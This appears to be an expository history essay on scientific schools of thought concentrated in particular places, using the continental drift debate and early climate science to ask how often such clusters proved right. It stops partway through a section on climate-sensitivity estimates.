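# Geographically concentrated schools of thought in science and whether they proved right

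## Why scientific belief can follow place, and what it means to be proved right

In most scientific disputes, the two sides work in the same countries and often in the same departments. In some, though, where a researcher trained is a good guide to what he or she believes. Physicists in the French city of Nancy mistakenly reported a new kind of radiation in 1903, which most laboratories abroad could not find. A few groups in Canada kept working on neural networks when most of computer science had lost interest, and they proved largely right. Clustering alone is therefore little help in judging whether a belief is correct. The same difficulty arises with the current worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, which is far more common in some research communities than in others.

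The careers of two researchers show this pattern in the argument over continental drift, the idea that the continents have moved long distances over the Earth's surface, which the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912. Ted Irving (1927–2014) studied geology at Cambridge, Allan Cox (1926–1987) studied geophysics at Berkeley, and in the 1950s both took up paleomagnetism, the study of magnetism in old rocks. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field and keep that direction. The tilt of the magnetization gives the latitude at which the rock formed, because field lines are level near the magnetic equator and steep near the poles. Its compass bearing gives the direction of the pole, and a researcher can combine the latitude and direction to calculate where the pole was. If two continents have not moved relative to each other, their rocks of the same age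 should give the same pole position. If the pole seems to move over time but the positions calculated from all continents match, "polar wander", a shift of the pole relative to the whole surface, can explain the movement without drift. If the continents have drifted, rocks of the same age from different continents should give different pole positions.

Irving recounted how he came to the question in *Down to Earth With* (Burgess, 2018). His undergraduate reading list at Cambridge included Wegener's book and *Our Wandering Continents* by the South African geologist Alex du Toit. He worked out that, if Wegener was right, India had moved farthest in latitude. In late 1951 or early 1952 he wrote to the head of India's geological survey for samples, and he found that the lavas had probably formed south of the equator. In 1954 he took a job in Australia. According to the Geological Society of London's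 obituary, *Edward Irving 1927 2014*, the polar path he found there differed so much from the British and North American ones that many geophysicists took it as the decisive sign that drift was real.

Cox reached the opposite conclusion. According to the historian Frankel, in *Cox, Allan Verne*, Cox's teacher John Verhoogen heard of Irving's Indian result and suggested finding a pole from North American rocks of similar age. Cox sampled eight lava flows in Oregon, and his pole was very close to Irving's Indian one. Because the poles from two continents agreed, in 1957 he chose rapid polar wander over drift. Three years later he and his colleague Richard Doell compiled every measurement they could get, including the British ones, and thanked Irving for discussions. Cox and Doell (1960), in *Review of Paleomagnetism*, concluded that a rapidly changing magnetic field might explain the results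 from the Mesozoic and early Tertiary, very roughly 250 to 40 million years ago, more plausibly than large-scale drift. As late as 1965 Cox thought Irving had exaggerated the case.

Irving was right, both in the wider argument and about Oregon. In 1959 he had suggested that the block of crust Cox sampled there had rotated, which would make the pole position calculated from its rocks wrong. Cox dismissed this at the time and accepted it after the wider argument was over.

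Place affected how likely scientists at Berkeley and Cambridge were to believe in drift, but it did not determine anyone's opinion. Krauskopf (1997), in *Allan V. Cox*, quotes Cox's recollection that Berkeley graduate students heard about drift in lectures only from Verhoogen, so they formed a club, barred the faculty and voted on the matter by secret ballot. Drift won narrowly. Cox had the one sympathetic teacher in the department and regarded drift as a real possibility. His skepticism seems to have owed more to the Oregon rocks than to the lectures. At Cambridge, Keith Runcorn, the physicist who recruited Irving into the subject, attributed the mismatch between the British and American poles to systematic error until 1956.

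A concentrated school is a group of researchers, mostly in a few institutions or one country, who share a contested view that is much rarer elsewhere. "Mostly" and "much rarer" have no exact thresholds, but the British-trained paleomagnetists of the late 1950s, who worked in a handful of laboratories in England and Australia, clearly fit. A group can meet this definition whether or not its view is correct.

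### Routes from place to belief

The most respectable reason for scientific belief to cluster by place is that the evidence is clustered too. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) surveys the early response by country. Dutch geologists, deeply involved with the Indonesian archipelago, embraced drift enthusiastically because it solved problems they had there, and the Swiss found it the best framework for the Alps. The Scandinavians were friendly to the idea but could not use it to interpret their own very ancient rocks. Access to instruments can also concentrate evidence in one place. Irving recalled that Runcorn's project was possible because the British physicist Patrick Blackett had just built an unusually sensitive magnetometer. People working where evidence for a true claim is most plentiful should believe it sooner, so a cluster of believers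 is a mild sign that they are right.

Local evidence can also mislead, as Cox's measurements from Oregon did. Frankel judges them clearly reliable, but Oregon had an unusual history of its own that nobody could detect from Oregon evidence alone.

Teachers and hiring also make belief follow place, but their connection with truth is looser, because they can help a school grow whether or not it is right. Irving remarked to Burgess that some universities did not teach drift at all because the faculty thought it incorrect, so a student there would have had to find the idea alone. Cambridge could put Wegener on a reading list partly because British opinion had never settled against drift. *The British Reception of Alfred Wegener's Continental Drift Hypothesis* (2007) describes fierce attacks after 1922 but also a cautiously favorable camp. Runcorn later moved to Newcastle, where a student of his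 and two colleagues who joined him there went on to collect rocks from three more continents.

In a large survey for *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) asked authors in 15 fields how much particular papers they had cited had influenced their own work. Papers from the author's own institution had the most influence, and knowing the cited author personally raised the odds of a higher influence rating by a factor of about 1.8. But influence was lower when the two authors shared a department, which the researchers explain by suggesting that close colleagues know too much of the same material to surprise one another. So a university is not simply an echo chamber, though the survey measured influence rather than agreement, and people can be influenced by ideas they reject.

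In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) measured how many co-authorship links separated reviewers from the authors whose work they judged. They studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. Reviewers gave scores about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to the authors. The researchers attributed this pattern to schools of thought. Favoritism could explain the higher scores from direct collaborators, but co-authors of co-authors also gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, though neither group had much to gain. The researchers had no separate measure of quality, so they could not tell whether the close reviewers were too generous or the distant ones too harsh.

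Judgments of this kind also affect who gets money and jobs. Teplitskiy and colleagues review earlier studies, one of which found that applicants for a Swedish medical fellowship scored 15% higher when they shared an institution with a reviewer. Another found that Italian promotion committees favored candidates from their members' own universities. Funding determines what gets measured as well as who measures it. Cox, Doell and their colleague Brent Dalrymple had a $120,000 grant from the National Science Foundation to date reversals of the Earth's magnetic field, but their employer, the US Geological Survey, refused them permission to build a mass spectrometer until early 1964, and they had to threaten to resign to get it. The resulting timescale became part of the evidence for drift, so a longer refusal would have delayed evidence against the prevailing American view.

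Language also matters. One book on ancient climates on Irving's list existed only in German, which he could not read, so he looked at the pictures. *The Reaction in Continental Europe* credits an early translation with helping the theory of drift in Spain and blames the language barrier for part of the cool French response. The language barrier can only be a partial explanation, because Wegener's book appeared in French in 1924, the same year as in Spanish, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Alfred Wegener's Arguments for Plate Tectonics*.

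The remaining explanation is politics, since Wegener was German and his book came out during the First World War. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* calls the French reception chauvinistic and lists postwar politics among the main influences on the continent's response. Yet Swiss geologists accepted drift quickly despite strong anti-German feeling, presumably because they needed to explain the Alps. Politics seems to have mattered more where geologists had less use for the theory.

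Of all these routes, only access to evidence ties belief to truth directly. A reading list, a grant panel, a translation or a national grudge can spread a mistaken idea about as well as a correct one. They need not do harm, since a good teacher may be passing on a sound judgment, but an outsider who sees only the cluster cannot tell. When shared training, authority or a lack of outside criticism keeps up an agreement that evidence does not support, the word for it is insularity. (Some historians would add national styles of reasoning to the list of causes, which is a more contentious proposal.)

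### What counts as being proved right

Most schools have one of four outcomes. A school is *vindicated* if researchers outside it later accept its central claim because of evidence. It is *refuted* if researchers later abandon that claim because of evidence or proof against it. It is *absorbed* if its rivals adopt its methods or some of its claims and drop the rest. It is *unresolved* if no evidence has yet decided between the school and its rivals.

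The words "because of evidence" matter because a school can die out when its founder retires, or take over a field by placing its students in good jobs, without being proved wrong or right. "Unresolved" describes a question only as of a given date. Continental drift was unresolved in 1930, when Wegener died with most geologists against him, and anyone who took their opposition as a refutation would have been mistaken.

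A school is also hard to judge because it rarely makes just one claim. Wegener held that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart, and later research confirmed this. He also suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides moved them, but critics soon showed that these forces were far too weak. He partly recognized the problem. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* quotes his remark in 1929 that "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared." Using astronomical observations that he admitted were inaccurate, he also estimated that Greenland and Scandinavia were separating at 11 meters a year. The University of Saskatchewan gives the true figure as about 2.5 centimeters, so his estimate was more than 400 times too high.

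So drift was vindicated, but the mechanism and rate proposed for it were refuted, and a critic who attacked only the mechanism was right. The verdict on a school therefore depends on which of its claims is considered central. It is fairest to use the claim that members and opponents disputed at the time, because hindsight makes it easy to treat whichever claim survived as the central one. Being right is also different from having reasoned well. Wegener's conclusion was true, though he cited a bad measurement to support it. Cox had good measurements but drew a false conclusion from them.

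### How much concentration tells an outsider

If someone knows only that a minority idea's supporters are geographically concentrated, they can use the likelihood ratio to judge whether this should raise or lower their confidence in the idea. The ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

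Suppose 10% of minority ideas are true. (The figures in this example are invented.) If true and false ideas are equally likely to start out concentrated, the ratio is 1. A tenth of the concentrated ideas are then true, whatever share of ideas starts out that way, so learning that an idea is concentrated doesn't change its chance of being true. This holds even if nearly all true ideas begin in one place. Famous discoveries that started in a single laboratory therefore don't show on their own that concentrated ideas are more likely to be true, because the failures may have started the same way.

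Now suppose that 60% of the true ideas start out concentrated and 80% of the false ones do, perhaps because false ideas are less likely to survive without a sheltered place. That gives 60 true concentrated ideas and 720 false ones, so the chance that a concentrated idea is true is 60 out of 780, or about 7.7%. This is only a small drop from 10%. The ratio of the true ideas' percentage to the false ideas' percentage is 0.75. If the two percentages are swapped, the chance rises to about 12.9%. Raising it to 50% would take a ratio of 9, which concentration alone is very unlikely to supply. Telling insight from insularity therefore has to depend mostly on other features of a school.

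Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for scientific theories, which would be hard because the count would have to include ideas that everyone has forgotten. The closest evidence comes from *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, in which Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 published claims about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes against a large program of automated experiments. Claims from centralized communities held up less often. In the preprint, Danchev and colleagues reported that this was true even of widely accepted claims, and they linked the better record of decentralized communities to more independent teams and more varied methods. This suggests a ratio below 1, at least in that area of biology. But "centralized" there means that the same people keep collaborating, not that they work in the same town, and claims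 about single genes are much narrower than a theory of the Earth.

Disbelief can also be geographically concentrated, and then the skeptics may be the insular group. By 1960, according to Frankel, almost every major paleomagnetist favored continental drift except Cox, Doell and John Graham, all three Americans. American geologists generally shared their doubts, but it is not clear that those geologists had good grounds for their confidence. *American Intransigence* (2007), a study of the 1920s debates, disputes the common view that the papers read against Wegener at a 1926 symposium in New York were strong enough to justify rejecting drift in every form.

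Whether a view is in the minority depends on which experts one counts. In 1960 continental drift was a minority view among American geologists but the majority view among specialists in rock magnetism. An outsider who initially gave drift a 10% chance because "most experts" doubted it had already chosen, perhaps without noticing, which experts to count.

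## Continental drift and its uneven acceptance

By 1960 most American geologists had rejected continental drift for more than thirty years, while many in South Africa, India and Switzerland had long accepted it. Both groups had access to much the same evidence, a large part of which Wegener had compiled before he died in 1930.

### Wegener's case

Wegener called his single landmass Pangaea and thought it had lasted from about 300 million to 100 million years ago. In 1910 he noticed in a new atlas that the edges of Africa and South America matched below the water as well as at the coast. The next year he read that fossils also linked the two, and he looked for more connections. As O'Hara describes in *Continental Drift* (2018), Wegener found that the Cape Mountains of South Africa continue south of Buenos Aires, and that very old rocks in Brazil match those on the west African coast. He compared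 the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges fit together and whose lines of print match across the tears.

Wegener also had an explanation for puzzling traces of ice. Between about 300 and 250 million years ago, in the Permo-Carboniferous, glaciers left rubble and scratched rock in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. If the continents had always been where they are now, the ice must have spread over most of the southern hemisphere and into the Indian tropics, while the north had almost none. But if they once lay together around the South Pole, the ice covered an area no larger than the ice sheets of the recent ice ages. The same fossil plant, *Glossopteris*, generally appears just above the glacial layers. Frankel suggests in *The Continental Drift Controversy* that this kind of agreement was Wegener's strongest argument. When Wegener fitted the continents together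 by their shapes and rocks, the traces of ancient climates also fell at sensible latitudes.

Geologists already had other ways to explain the shared fossils, mostly based on the belief that the Earth was cooling and shrinking. Oreskes describes the two main versions in *Continental Drift*. In Europe, the Austrian Eduard Suess compared the Earth to a drying apple, with mountains as the wrinkles in its skin. He thought parts of the crust had collapsed to form ocean floor, so plants and animals could have spread across land that later sank. In the United States, James Dwight Dana held that the continents and oceans had been in place since the Earth first solidified, and that mountains formed where the two met. *Historic Dispute* traces this view to American geologists' experience of the Appalachians, a coastal range.

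By the 1920s, two findings had weakened the theory that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled. Physicists had found that radioactive rocks produce heat, which undermined the idea of steady cooling. Gravity surveys had also shown that continents float on denser material, a condition called isostasy, so a continent could not sink to the bottom of an ocean. The fossils still seemed to require a land connection, and Wegener explained them by proposing that the continents had moved sideways.

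Later research also bore out his account of the southern ice. But he was wrong about more than the forces and the speed. He imagined the continents plowing through the ocean floor, whereas they ride on plates that usually include ocean floor. He also thought that the South Atlantic had opened before the North Atlantic.

His dates were worse. According to O'Hara, Wegener used a survey of twenty paleontologists to date the breaks between continents. Most of the data put the separation of Europe and North America in the Jurassic, more than 140 million years ago, but he put it within the last few million years. He also matched the rubble that recent ice sheets had left on the two sides of the Atlantic. The late date helps explain his impossible speeds, because opening the same ocean in a hundredth of the time requires a hundred times the speed. His first estimate for Greenland and Europe, in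 1912, was already about 2 meters a year.

### Who believed it

Many geologists saw some merit in continental drift at first. Frankel finds that, as the excitement faded during the 1920s, scientists' opinions of drift came to depend strongly on their specialty and the region they studied. Those who worked on the southern glacial deposits favored it, while those who worked in regions they considered geologically self-contained, especially North America and the Soviet Union, rejected it.

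Alexander du Toit was the ablest defender of continental drift in South Africa. In 1923 he went to South America to check Wegener's matches in the field, and he found strong support for them. The Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for the trip after Reginald Daly, a geologist at Harvard, lobbied for the money. Du Toit published his comparison of South America and Africa in 1927 and *Our Wandering Continents*, which Irving read as a student, in 1937.

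The Scientist's *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time* calls drift effectively proved by 1937. That seems too strong, since nobody had yet confirmed the movement by measurement. But the leading American opponents knew du Toit's evidence, because he mailed them his book. Master quotes their replies in *The reception of "Our Wandering Continents" (1937)*. Charles Schuchert at Yale and Bailey Willis at Stanford both told him he had made the best possible case for a view they did not share. Walter Bucher, in Cincinnati, was "profoundly gratified" by the facts but doubted that they required drift.

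Frankel also describes a favorable reception in India and South America. Opinion in Europe was mixed, with the Dutch and Swiss enthusiastic and the French cool. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* reports that Belgian geologists thought the Earth's surface too symmetrical to be the remains of a broken landmass. Most Italians rejected the theory, and German opinion ranged from fury to active support. Several Austrians had published their own theories based on a shrinking Earth, and Swiss influence only partly changed their minds.

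The American response was the most hostile, though it was not unanimous. Daly argued that continents could slide slowly downhill over a glassy layer beneath them. In 1937 he complained to du Toit that the book did not list him as a sympathizer, though he had been "imploring" American geologists for 18 years to take the idea seriously. Howard Baker of Detroit, who had his own version of drift, told du Toit that few American geologists would question the accepted principles of their subject because "they all like their jobs too well." Still, dissenters could get into print. Dutch notes in *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* that the American geologist Frank Taylor published 43 pages on his theory of moving continents in the *Bulletin of the Geological Society of America* in 1910, before Wegener had published anything on drift.

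The rocks that geologists studied probably explain much of this pattern. The best evidence comes from Americans who worked in Antarctica. Frankel describes how William Long became a mobilist, a believer in moving continents, after he returned from Antarctica, and how Warren Hamilton found new evidence of drift there. Two people are a small sample, but their views are easier to attribute to the rocks than to their teachers.

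Australia has the same glacial deposits and fossil plants, but fixism, the belief that continents stay where they are, was popular there until the mid-1960s. Some South African geologists were fixists too. Many geologists seem to have taken drift seriously because of the southern rocks, but not everyone who had this evidence accepted it. Du Toit's presence may explain some of the difference between South Africa and Australia, though that is a guess.

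### Why American geologists rejected it

Wegener's lack of a workable mechanism, the usual explanation for the rejection of drift, does not explain why Europeans and Americans responded differently, since the Europeans who accepted drift had no better mechanism than the Americans who rejected it. Criticism of the mechanism also came from Britain, where Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist at Cambridge, was one of the critics who showed that Wegener's forces were too weak. Frankel agrees that this kind of criticism was especially damaging.

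Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a promising mechanism for drift, which geologists on both sides of the Atlantic could read about. He suggested that radioactive heat keeps the rock of the Earth's mantle slowly circulating. The rock rises under the mid-ocean ridges, sinks at the deep trenches and drags the continents along in between. Oreskes reports that many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause of drift, but that American opposition did not weaken. The lack of an accepted mechanism may help explain why drift lost ground in so many places in the 1930s, but it doesn't explain why Americans were so much more hostile to it.

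In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes (1999) uses archives on three continents to argue that American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with their standards for doing geology. One standard was the "method of multiple working hypotheses", named by the Chicago geologist Thomas Chamberlin, under which geologists were supposed to gather observations and weigh several explanations against them. Wegener announced his answer in his first chapter and spent the rest of the book defending it, which looked like advocacy to Americans.

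Americans were also attached to John Pratt's version of isostasy, in which high ground stands high because the rock beneath it is less dense. In George Airy's version, it stands high because the crust there is thicker. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie used Pratt's version to predict variations in gravity across the United States very precisely. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, as in Airy's version, so drift seemed to contradict some of the country's best geophysics.

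Oreskes's other reason is uniformitarianism, the principle of using the present to interpret the past. Geologists routinely inferred ancient climates from fossil animals, and if the continents had moved, land in the tropics might not have had tropical animals.

Not all of these reasons explain why Europeans reacted differently. The argument about isostasy explains it fairly well, because Hayford and Bowie succeeded with American measurements. Uniformitarianism does not, because British geologists were more open to drift even though its most famous champion, Charles Lyell, was British.

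The argument about method is harder to judge, and it raises the question of whether countries have their own scientific styles. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, reports that Mott Greene, a biographer of Wegener, attributes the demand for more than a plausible theory to an "Anglo-American school". If the British shared this standard, it can't explain why they were more receptive to drift than the Americans.

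Americans did not always meet the standard either. In the early 1930s Schuchert and Willis proposed that narrow strips of land, like the Isthmus of Panama, had once joined the continents and later sunk. As Oreskes points out, the only evidence for these strips was the fossils that the two men wanted to explain. Their American colleagues widely accepted the idea anyway.

O'Hara prefers the simpler explanation that most of the evidence was in the southern hemisphere, where few Americans apart from Daly knew the geology. Dutch agrees, and adds that a great southern ice age was hard to reconcile with North America's warm climate at the time. This explains the difference from Europe well, since geologists from the colonial powers often worked in the south. It also explains why Antarctica changed American minds.

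Many historians see the 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists in New York as the turning point. *American Intransigence* argues that Americans had discussed drift extensively before then, and that the meeting mattered much less than a 1928 volume that only purported to contain its papers. It blames the final rejection of drift on a few powerful geologists who ignored foreign opinion, and gives most weight to coordinated articles by Willis and Schuchert in 1932.

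Krill (2011) makes a similar case in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, drawing on textbooks, several of them by Schuchert, Willis and other opponents of drift. He admits that he began by looking for cover-ups, so his claim of a concerted effort calls for some caution. But a few textbook authors could plausibly shape opinion across one country more easily than anyone could across Europe, where each country had its own authorities.

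Unfamiliarity with the southern rocks was probably the biggest reason for resistance to drift, though American isostasy and a few determined leaders also contributed. Geologists in the 1920s had good reasons to doubt Wegener, whose dates and proposed forces were wrong. The later resistance is harder to defend. Frankel writes that most opponents of drift took little or no notice when British paleomagnetists produced new evidence in the 1950s. Some did not understand it, some never read the key papers and some dismissed it on hearsay, which can fairly be called insular. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* cites more charitable historians, who say that most geologists knew little about rock magnetism and that many chose to wait and see because the specialists themselves were divided.

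### How the sea floor settled it

The decisive evidence came from the ocean floor, and Americans collected much of it. The US Navy had been funding surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War. The ships towed sensitive magnetometers, a technology first developed to find mines and submarines. The geologist Milsom, who criticizes Oreskes for having no feel for attitudes in the 1950s, points out that marine geologists were very rare just after the war and that the little they knew made the oceans look dull.

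In 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea of a circulating mantle, partly because of the British work on magnetism. He suggested that hot rock rises at the mid-ocean ridges, hardens into new sea floor and moves away on both sides until it sinks at the trenches. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain and Lawrence Morley in Canada independently worked out how to test this. As rock cools, it keeps the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time, so a spreading sea floor should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, with matching patterns on each side of a ridge.

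By 1966 researchers had confirmed this. The stripes matched the timescale of reversals that Cox's group and others had worked out from lava on land, and cores of deep-sea mud contained the same sequence. Once the reversals were dated, researchers could calculate the speed of spreading from each stripe's distance from the ridge. Frankel notes that the resulting dates for the opening of the Atlantic agreed with those from paleomagnetism on land.

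Earthquakes provided a separate test. Long fractures cut the mid-ocean ridges into segments and offset each segment from the next. If a fracture had torn apart a ridge that was once straight, the rock on its two sides should slip in the direction of the offset. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson argued that, if each segment is producing new sea floor, the rock between two segments must slip the opposite way. By 1967 the American seismologist Lynn Sykes had used earthquake records to show that the rock slips as Wilson predicted. A new worldwide network of seismographs, built to monitor nuclear tests, made such work much easier. It also showed that earthquakes on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, which had seemed scattered over a broad strip, follow a very thin line.

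In 1967 and 1968 Jason Morgan at Princeton, and Daniel McKenzie and Robert Parker at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, combined these results into the theory of plate tectonics. They treated the Earth's outer shell as a set of rigid plates. A rigid plate moving over a sphere turns around a fixed point, so the fractures along any one ridge should be arcs of circles around the same point, and they were. The slip directions of present-day earthquakes gave the same point, and the magnetic stripes showed that the plates had moved in a consistent way for tens of millions of years.

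American opinion then changed quickly. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reports that in April 1967 geologists were still split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who wanted more. By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences. Frankel points out the irony that geologists had treated the lack of a mechanism as a strong objection to drift for more than forty years, then accepted plate tectonics almost at once even though it did not explain what drives the plates.

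A few people held out. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* (2000) mentions American critics who still argued in 1974 that the sea floor was extremely old. In 1976 Jeffreys, aged 85, rejected both the spreading and the sinking of the sea floor. Dutch recalls that other skeptics retreated in stages, accepting plate movements for the last 200 million years but not for earlier periods.

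Pellegrini objects to the view that evidence alone settled the debate. He notes that versions of drift go back to 1596, and he thinks broad habits of thought shaped what each side would accept. Those habits may help explain why acceptance took so long, but they do not easily explain why so many American geologists, who had opposed drift for different reasons, changed their minds within about five years of the magnetic results.

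### The Soviet Union and Japan

Soviet opposition was partly political. *Murat Kamaletdinov and the struggle for acceptance of the thrust-nappe theory* (Farkhutdinov and Farkhutdinov, 2017) describes how officials in the 1930s condemned mobilism as bourgeois. The geologist Georgiy Frederix had argued that great sheets of rock in the Ural Mountains had slid sideways over younger rock, and the authorities executed him in 1938. The charges included deliberately misreading a geological section and joining a plot to kill Stalin. It is unclear how much his theory contributed to his death, because the police were also shooting engineers who had no part in the dispute.

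The ban ended after Stalin died, but the influential geologist Vladimir Beloussov continued to lead a fixist school, and students learned from maps that left out the sliding sheets. In *Plate tectonics and tectonic generalisations*, Beloussov complained that geologists had accepted the new theory quickly and without much thought. Milsom thinks it was no coincidence that such fierce opposition came from a country that spans a continent, far from the simpler geology of the oceans. The opposition was not universal, however. *Russian Geology and the Plate Tectonics Revolution* (2002) acknowledges that it was serious but argues that Western accounts usually exaggerate it and overlook Russian contributions to the theory.

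Tomari, in *Why was the Japanese geological community so late in accepting Plate Tectonics?*, finds that Japanese geophysicists accepted plate tectonics in the early 1970s, but many geologists did so only after the mid-1980s. He gives several reasons for the delay. Most geologists saw their job as working out the history of the Japanese islands and had little interest in a global theory. An association that had grown out of the postwar democracy movement had great influence over grants, prizes, university posts and degrees. Its members had their own theory of mountain building, and some also disliked plate tectonics for being American. A prominent professor at the University of Tokyo, committed to an older account of the islands' history, consistently opposed the new one.

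Local rocks cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan lies where ocean floor sinks beneath the land, and much of the country consists of material scraped off the sinking plates. Its geologists had excellent evidence for plate tectonics nearby, but they may not have been able to use it at first. Shibazaki, in *The Lost Decade of Acceptance of Plate Tectonics*, reports that many Japanese geologists deny there was any delay, and points to the rapid progress of research methods in the 1970s. One of these methods, dating rocks by the microscopic sea fossils called radiolaria, became widespread in Japan only after 1979. Tomari also thinks that most geologists accepted the new theory when it explained observations that the older ones could not.

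## Early climate science and its small group of laboratories

While geologists argued about continental drift, far fewer people worked on the theory that carbon dioxide from coal and oil would warm the Earth. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, an English engineer and a few laboratories in the United States and Sweden did much of the important work. They turned out to be right, but whether they formed a school is less clear.

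The idea that carbon dioxide warms the Earth is older than any of these laboratories. Sunlight passes easily through the air and heats the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Some gases absorb this radiation and so keep the surface warm. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius in Stockholm calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6 °C. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, reports that he was trying to explain the ice ages and worried little about future warming. He thought a doubling would take about three thousand years at the rate people were then burning coal, and a few degrees of warming seemed welcome in Sweden.

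### Why more carbon dioxide still matters

Experts soon dismissed the idea, largely because of an experiment that another Swede, Knut Ångström, published in 1900. His assistant sent infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide, then removed a third of the gas. The amount of radiation that got through hardly changed. Ångström concluded that the gas already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make almost no difference. Water vapor, which is far more plentiful in the air, also seemed to absorb the same wavelengths.

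The assistant reported a change of no more than 0.4%, slightly below the figure of about 1% from a modern calculation. The larger mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in the tube. The atmosphere consists of many layers, each of which absorbs and emits radiation. The Earth loses heat to space from the high, thin layers, where radiation can escape without another layer absorbing it. Extra carbon dioxide makes those layers more opaque, so the radiation that escapes has to come from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The Earth then loses less heat than it gains from the Sun, and it warms until the two balance again. This happens even if the air near the ground already absorbs everything. Water vapor does not prevent it either, because the upper layers contain very little.

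Arrhenius made part of this argument in a long reply, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4 °C of warming, but he published in a physics journal that few meteorologists read. As late as 1951 the American Meteorological Society's standard handbook reported that scientists had abandoned the theory because water vapor already absorbed the same radiation as carbon dioxide. The experts were confidently wrong for half a century, though apparently more from neglect than from the kind of hostility that continental drift met in America.

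A simple modern approximation, which appears in Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes's *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, gives the extra heating:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here ΔF is the added heating in watts per square meter, C₀ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the new concentration and ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, C/C₀ is 2 and ln 2 is about 0.693, so the added heating is 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square meter. Only the ratio matters, so going from 300 to 600 parts per million adds as much heating as going from 600 to 1,200. Each extra ton of gas therefore has a little less effect than the one before. Ångström was right about this weakening, but more gas always adds some heating.

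### From Callendar to Keeling

Guy Stewart Callendar, an English expert on steam technology who apparently studied the weather as a hobby, revived the theory in 1938. He compiled temperature records and found that the world had warmed since the 19th century. He inferred from old measurements that carbon dioxide had risen by about 10% over a hundred years, and he argued that this explained the warming. He estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by 2 °C.

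Meteorologists had good objections to Callendar's argument. The old carbon dioxide measurements were unreliable, since readings rose near a flock of sheep and fell in London on a bank holiday. The oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air and might absorb any surplus. Callendar had also ignored the heat that rising air carries, and a warmer world might have more clouds, which would reflect sunlight. AIP judges that his critics reasoned well enough and that the warming before 1940 was mainly natural. Callendar, like Wegener, therefore reached a true conclusion partly from bad evidence.

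Testing his critics' objections required better data, and Cold War research funding paid for much of it. Scientific American's *The Discovery of Global Warming* says a sharp increase in government funding, especially from military agencies, made the work of the 1950s possible. Weapons engineers needed to know how air absorbs infrared radiation. New measurements showed that at low pressure the broad bands of absorption split into narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the most important lines of carbon dioxide did not coincide with those of water vapor. In 1956 Gilbert Plass, a physicist who normally did calculations for weapons engineers, used a computer to work through the spectrum line by line and the atmosphere layer by layer. He found that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 to 4 °C of warming. Few people trusted the number because his calculation left out changes in clouds and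 water vapor, but it refuted the argument about saturation.

The next question was how much carbon dioxide the oceans would absorb. Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, used radioactive carbon to trace how the gas moves between air and sea. They found that surface water takes up a typical molecule within about a decade, which seemed reassuring. But Revelle, who knew seawater chemistry well, realized that it pushes much of the gas back into the air, so the surface layer could take up barely a tenth of what a simple calculation suggested. His explanation was hard to follow, and many scientists missed the point until two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained it clearly in 1959. Bolin and Eriksson also expected carbon dioxide to rise by about 25% by 2000, assuming that industry would keep growing exponentially.

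Nobody had yet shown that the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was rising. A Scandinavian group set up 15 measuring stations, but their readings differed by as much as a factor of two, and a leading authority thought such measurements "almost hopeless". Charles David Keeling, whom Revelle and Suess hired, believed he could find and remove the sources of this noise. He used far more precise instruments in Antarctica and on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, where the air was clean. In 1960, with two full years of Antarctic data, he reported that the level was rising about as fast as it should if the oceans were not absorbing most of the emissions. Much of the Scandinavian noise turned out to come from poor methods of analysis. Good measurements were scarce partly because few people thought the precision was worth the money.

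### How much warming to expect

In 1963 the theory had another setback. Mitchell writes in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* that Fritz Möller found the calculated warming depended so heavily on a model's assumptions that the whole theory became "very questionable". His mistake, like Plass's, was to consider only the balance of radiation at the surface.

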